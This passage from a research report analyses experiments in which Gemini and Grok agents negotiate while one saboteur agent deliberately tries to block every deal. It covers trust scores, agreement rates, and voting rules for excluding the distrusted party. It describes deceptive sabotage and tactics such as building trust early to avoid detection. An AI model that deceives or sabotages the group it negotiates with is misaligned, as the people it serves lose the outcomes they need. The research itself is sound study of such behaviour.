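The table gives the percentage of games that ended in agreement. Ranges cover the three methods of forming trust.

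| Condition | Gemini, main setting | Gemini, second setting | Grok, main setting | Grok, second setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trust scores | 47 | 36.5 | 41.5 | 45.5 |
| Scores alone | 47–53 | 43–48.5 | 41–46.5 | 35.5–45 |
| Scores with advice | 45–50.5 | 42.5–52.5 | 50.5–53.5 | 58–68.5 |
| Advice, all scores fixed at 0.5 | 41.5 | 31 | 36.5 | 49 |
| Advice, random scores | 46.5 | 33.5 | 46.5 | 55.5 |

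Scores alone never raised agreement significantly. The margins of error were wide because each condition had only ten series of games. Gemini's rates in the second setting were 6.5 to 12 points higher with scores than without, so a modest benefit is possible.

Grok's agreement rate was 9 to 23 points higher with advice than without trust scores under every method. In the second setting, the two methods that raised it by 23 points also increased the honest parties' average gain over their minimum by more than 40 percent, so those parties weren't just accepting bad deals. Gemini's agreement rate rose by at most 16 points, although it had identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok when both used free judgement.

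The two controls test whether the advice would have worked without useful scores. When every score stayed at 0.5, agreement was lower than without trust in three of the four cases. Random scores made no significant difference. Real scores did better than fixed ones in all 12 comparisons and better than random ones in 11.

The advice therefore worked well only with accurate scores, but the 23-point figure probably overstates how much those scores helped. Grok's best result in the second setting was only 13 points above its result with random scores.

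### The trust-agreement gap

Sarker and colleagues define the trust-agreement gap as the agreement a group loses by not making the best use of the trust scores it has:

gap = highest agreement rate under any instruction − actual agreement rate

Both rates are for the same model with the same scores. Only the instruction about using the scores may change, so the gap between the rates doesn't measure how well the model detects saboteurs.

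Researchers can't test every possible instruction, but the best one must do at least as well as any they have tested, so the improvement from a tested instruction gives a lower bound on the gap. To find this bound for Grok, Sarker and colleagues ran a replay. They gave agents that had the advice the scores that agents had formed without it.

In the second setting, this raised the share of games ending in a deal from 35.5 to 66 percent when agents used beta scores. The gap was therefore at least 30.5 points, or 47 percent of the games that had ended without a deal. The lower bounds were 28 points for the rubric and 16.5 for free judgement. In the main setting, the lower bounds were 3.5 to 8 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

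The replay also shows that, in the second setting, almost all of the gain from the advice came from agents using the scores differently rather than forming better ones. The advice raised agreement by an average of 25 points when agents used the old scores and 25.8 points when they formed their own.

The bound includes any benefit of the advice that doesn't depend on knowing who the saboteur is. With every score fixed at 0.5, the same advice produced 49 percent agreement, 13.5 points above the 35.5 percent for beta scores alone. The other 17 points of the gap depended on informative scores. Agents with beta scores alone also agreed less often than agents with no scores, so some of the gap may come from harm done by unexplained scores.

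For Gemini, advice changed agreement by between −3.5 and 4 points across the two settings. This reveals no gap, but a different instruction might.

Researchers have found similar failures in simpler tasks. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model works out which option is best but doesn't act on it. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model moving through a maze that correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

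Models do sometimes act on reputation without advice. Ellawela (2026), in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*, had five GPT-5.1 agents play 50 games of Avalon, in which a leader chooses a team for each mission and hidden saboteurs try to make missions fail. The two agents with the best reputations after 20 games joined 46 percent more teams in the remaining games than the two with the worst. But each game assigned roles at random, so a good reputation was little help in identifying the current saboteurs. Agents can readily use trust to choose teammates, whereas Sarker and colleagues' agents had to work out how their distrust should affect their votes.

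### Losing deals that could have passed

Suppose the couriers' guild proposes a deal that meets every honest party's minimum. The privacy coalition and the transport department accept, and the aviation board rejects it. The deal passes with four votes for and one against if SkyDrop accepts, but fails with three for and two against if SkyDrop rejects it.

About 90 percent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores in the main setting were near misses like this, in which one hard bargainer and the saboteur together blocked a deal that suited every honest party. For Grok, the figure was up to 48 percent. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognized its own vote as decisive in only 0.8 percent of cases.

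Some agents drew the wrong conclusion from their distrust. One reasoned that the board was unlikely to accept, "leading to the deal's failure regardless of my vote". It was right about the board, but a deal can pass with one rejection. If the board is certain to reject, each honest party's vote matters more, because the deal passes only if all four honest parties accept. Other agents understood that they could settle but held out for a better offer, even when they trusted the proposer.

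People also find it hard to reason about the case in which their vote is decisive. In a voting experiment reported in *Hypothetical Thinking and Information Extraction in the Laboratory* (Esponda and Vespa, 2014), 50 to 80 percent of participants chose badly, depending on the feedback they received. SkyDrop only has to count to four, whereas the participants had the harder task of inferring what others' votes revealed about the right answer.

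The agents did act on distrust when deciding which proposals to accept. Among proposals that met their own minimum, they accepted 15 to 28 percent of the saboteur's and 48 to 60 percent of those from honest parties. This may have helped the saboteur, who fails if any deal passes. A deal worth 68 to SkyDrop is worth the same whoever proposes it. The advice to doubt the motive behind a distrusted party's offer encouraged this mistake, so better advice might raise agreement further.

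The advice was more useful to proposers. Without trust scores, at most 13 percent of the proposals that Sarker and colleagues classified were designed to pass without the saboteur. The share rose to 19 to 37 percent with scores alone, and to 41 to 52 percent with advice.

Gemini's hard bargainers ignored their trust scores or set them aside in 74 to 94 percent of the votes that caused near misses, compared with 10 to 16 percent for Grok. But their instructions were to reject deals that were only slightly above their minimum and not to worry about running out of time, so some of the gap may come from Gemini's agents following these instructions closely, not from an inability to use trust.

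### An easy saboteur to track

The saboteur kept the same name and role for all 20 games, so evidence against it could build up. It couldn't return under a new identity, as a fraudulent seller might.

A more skilful saboteur could also be harder to detect. Honest agents using free judgement with advice identified a Gemini saboteur in 97 to 99 percent of assessments and a Grok saboteur in 89 to 96 percent. In Ellawela's games, saboteurs sometimes let early missions succeed to build trust. They did this in 75 percent of games when they had more time to reason and in 36 percent when they had little.

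Sarker and colleagues tested only one saboteur at a time. Two saboteurs in a group of five could block every deal, because the three honest parties would be one vote short. The honest parties couldn't solve that problem by using trust scores better as long as both saboteurs' votes counted.

### Distrust compared with zero weight

Distrusting the board doesn't remove its vote. If the guild, the coalition and the transport department accept a deal while SkyDrop and the board reject it, the result depends on how the group treats the board's vote.

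| Rule | Acceptances needed | Result with three acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| Distrust the board but count its vote | 4 of 5 | Fails |
| Ignore the board's vote but still require four acceptances | 4 of 4 | Fails |
| Ignore the board's vote and require four fifths of the rest (3.2, rounded up) | 4 of 4 | Fails |
| Ignore the board's vote and still allow one rejection | 3 of 4 | Passes |

Giving a peer zero weight doesn't change the outcome here by itself, because a missing vote and a rejection both leave the deal one acceptance short. The group also has to lower the number of acceptances it needs. If the group had used the last rule and nobody had behaved differently, about 90 percent of Gemini's failed games in the main setting would have ended in a deal.

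Some international bodies have rules of this kind. When the European Union considers suspending a member's rights, Article 354 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* bars that state from voting and leaves it out of the total used to calculate the majority. With 27 members, a four-fifths majority would then require 21 states instead of 22.

The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) normally requires consensus, but it can override one member in clear cases of gross and uncorrected violations of its commitments. According to the OSCE's *Serbia and Montenegro suspended as a participating State*, it has used this exception only once. It suspended Serbia and Montenegro in 1992, and the country rejoined in 2000.

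Both rules apply to conduct that other members can identify and debate, whereas the negotiators would be acting on a trust score. Suppose Gemini's rubric led them to exclude SkyDrop by mistake under the last rule in the table. The other three honest parties could then pass deals without SkyDrop's consent and despite the board's rejection. They could choose the noise controls worth 0 to SkyDrop instead of the ones worth 44. The group would probably reach more agreements, so the mistaken exclusion would look successful if the group judged it by agreement rate.
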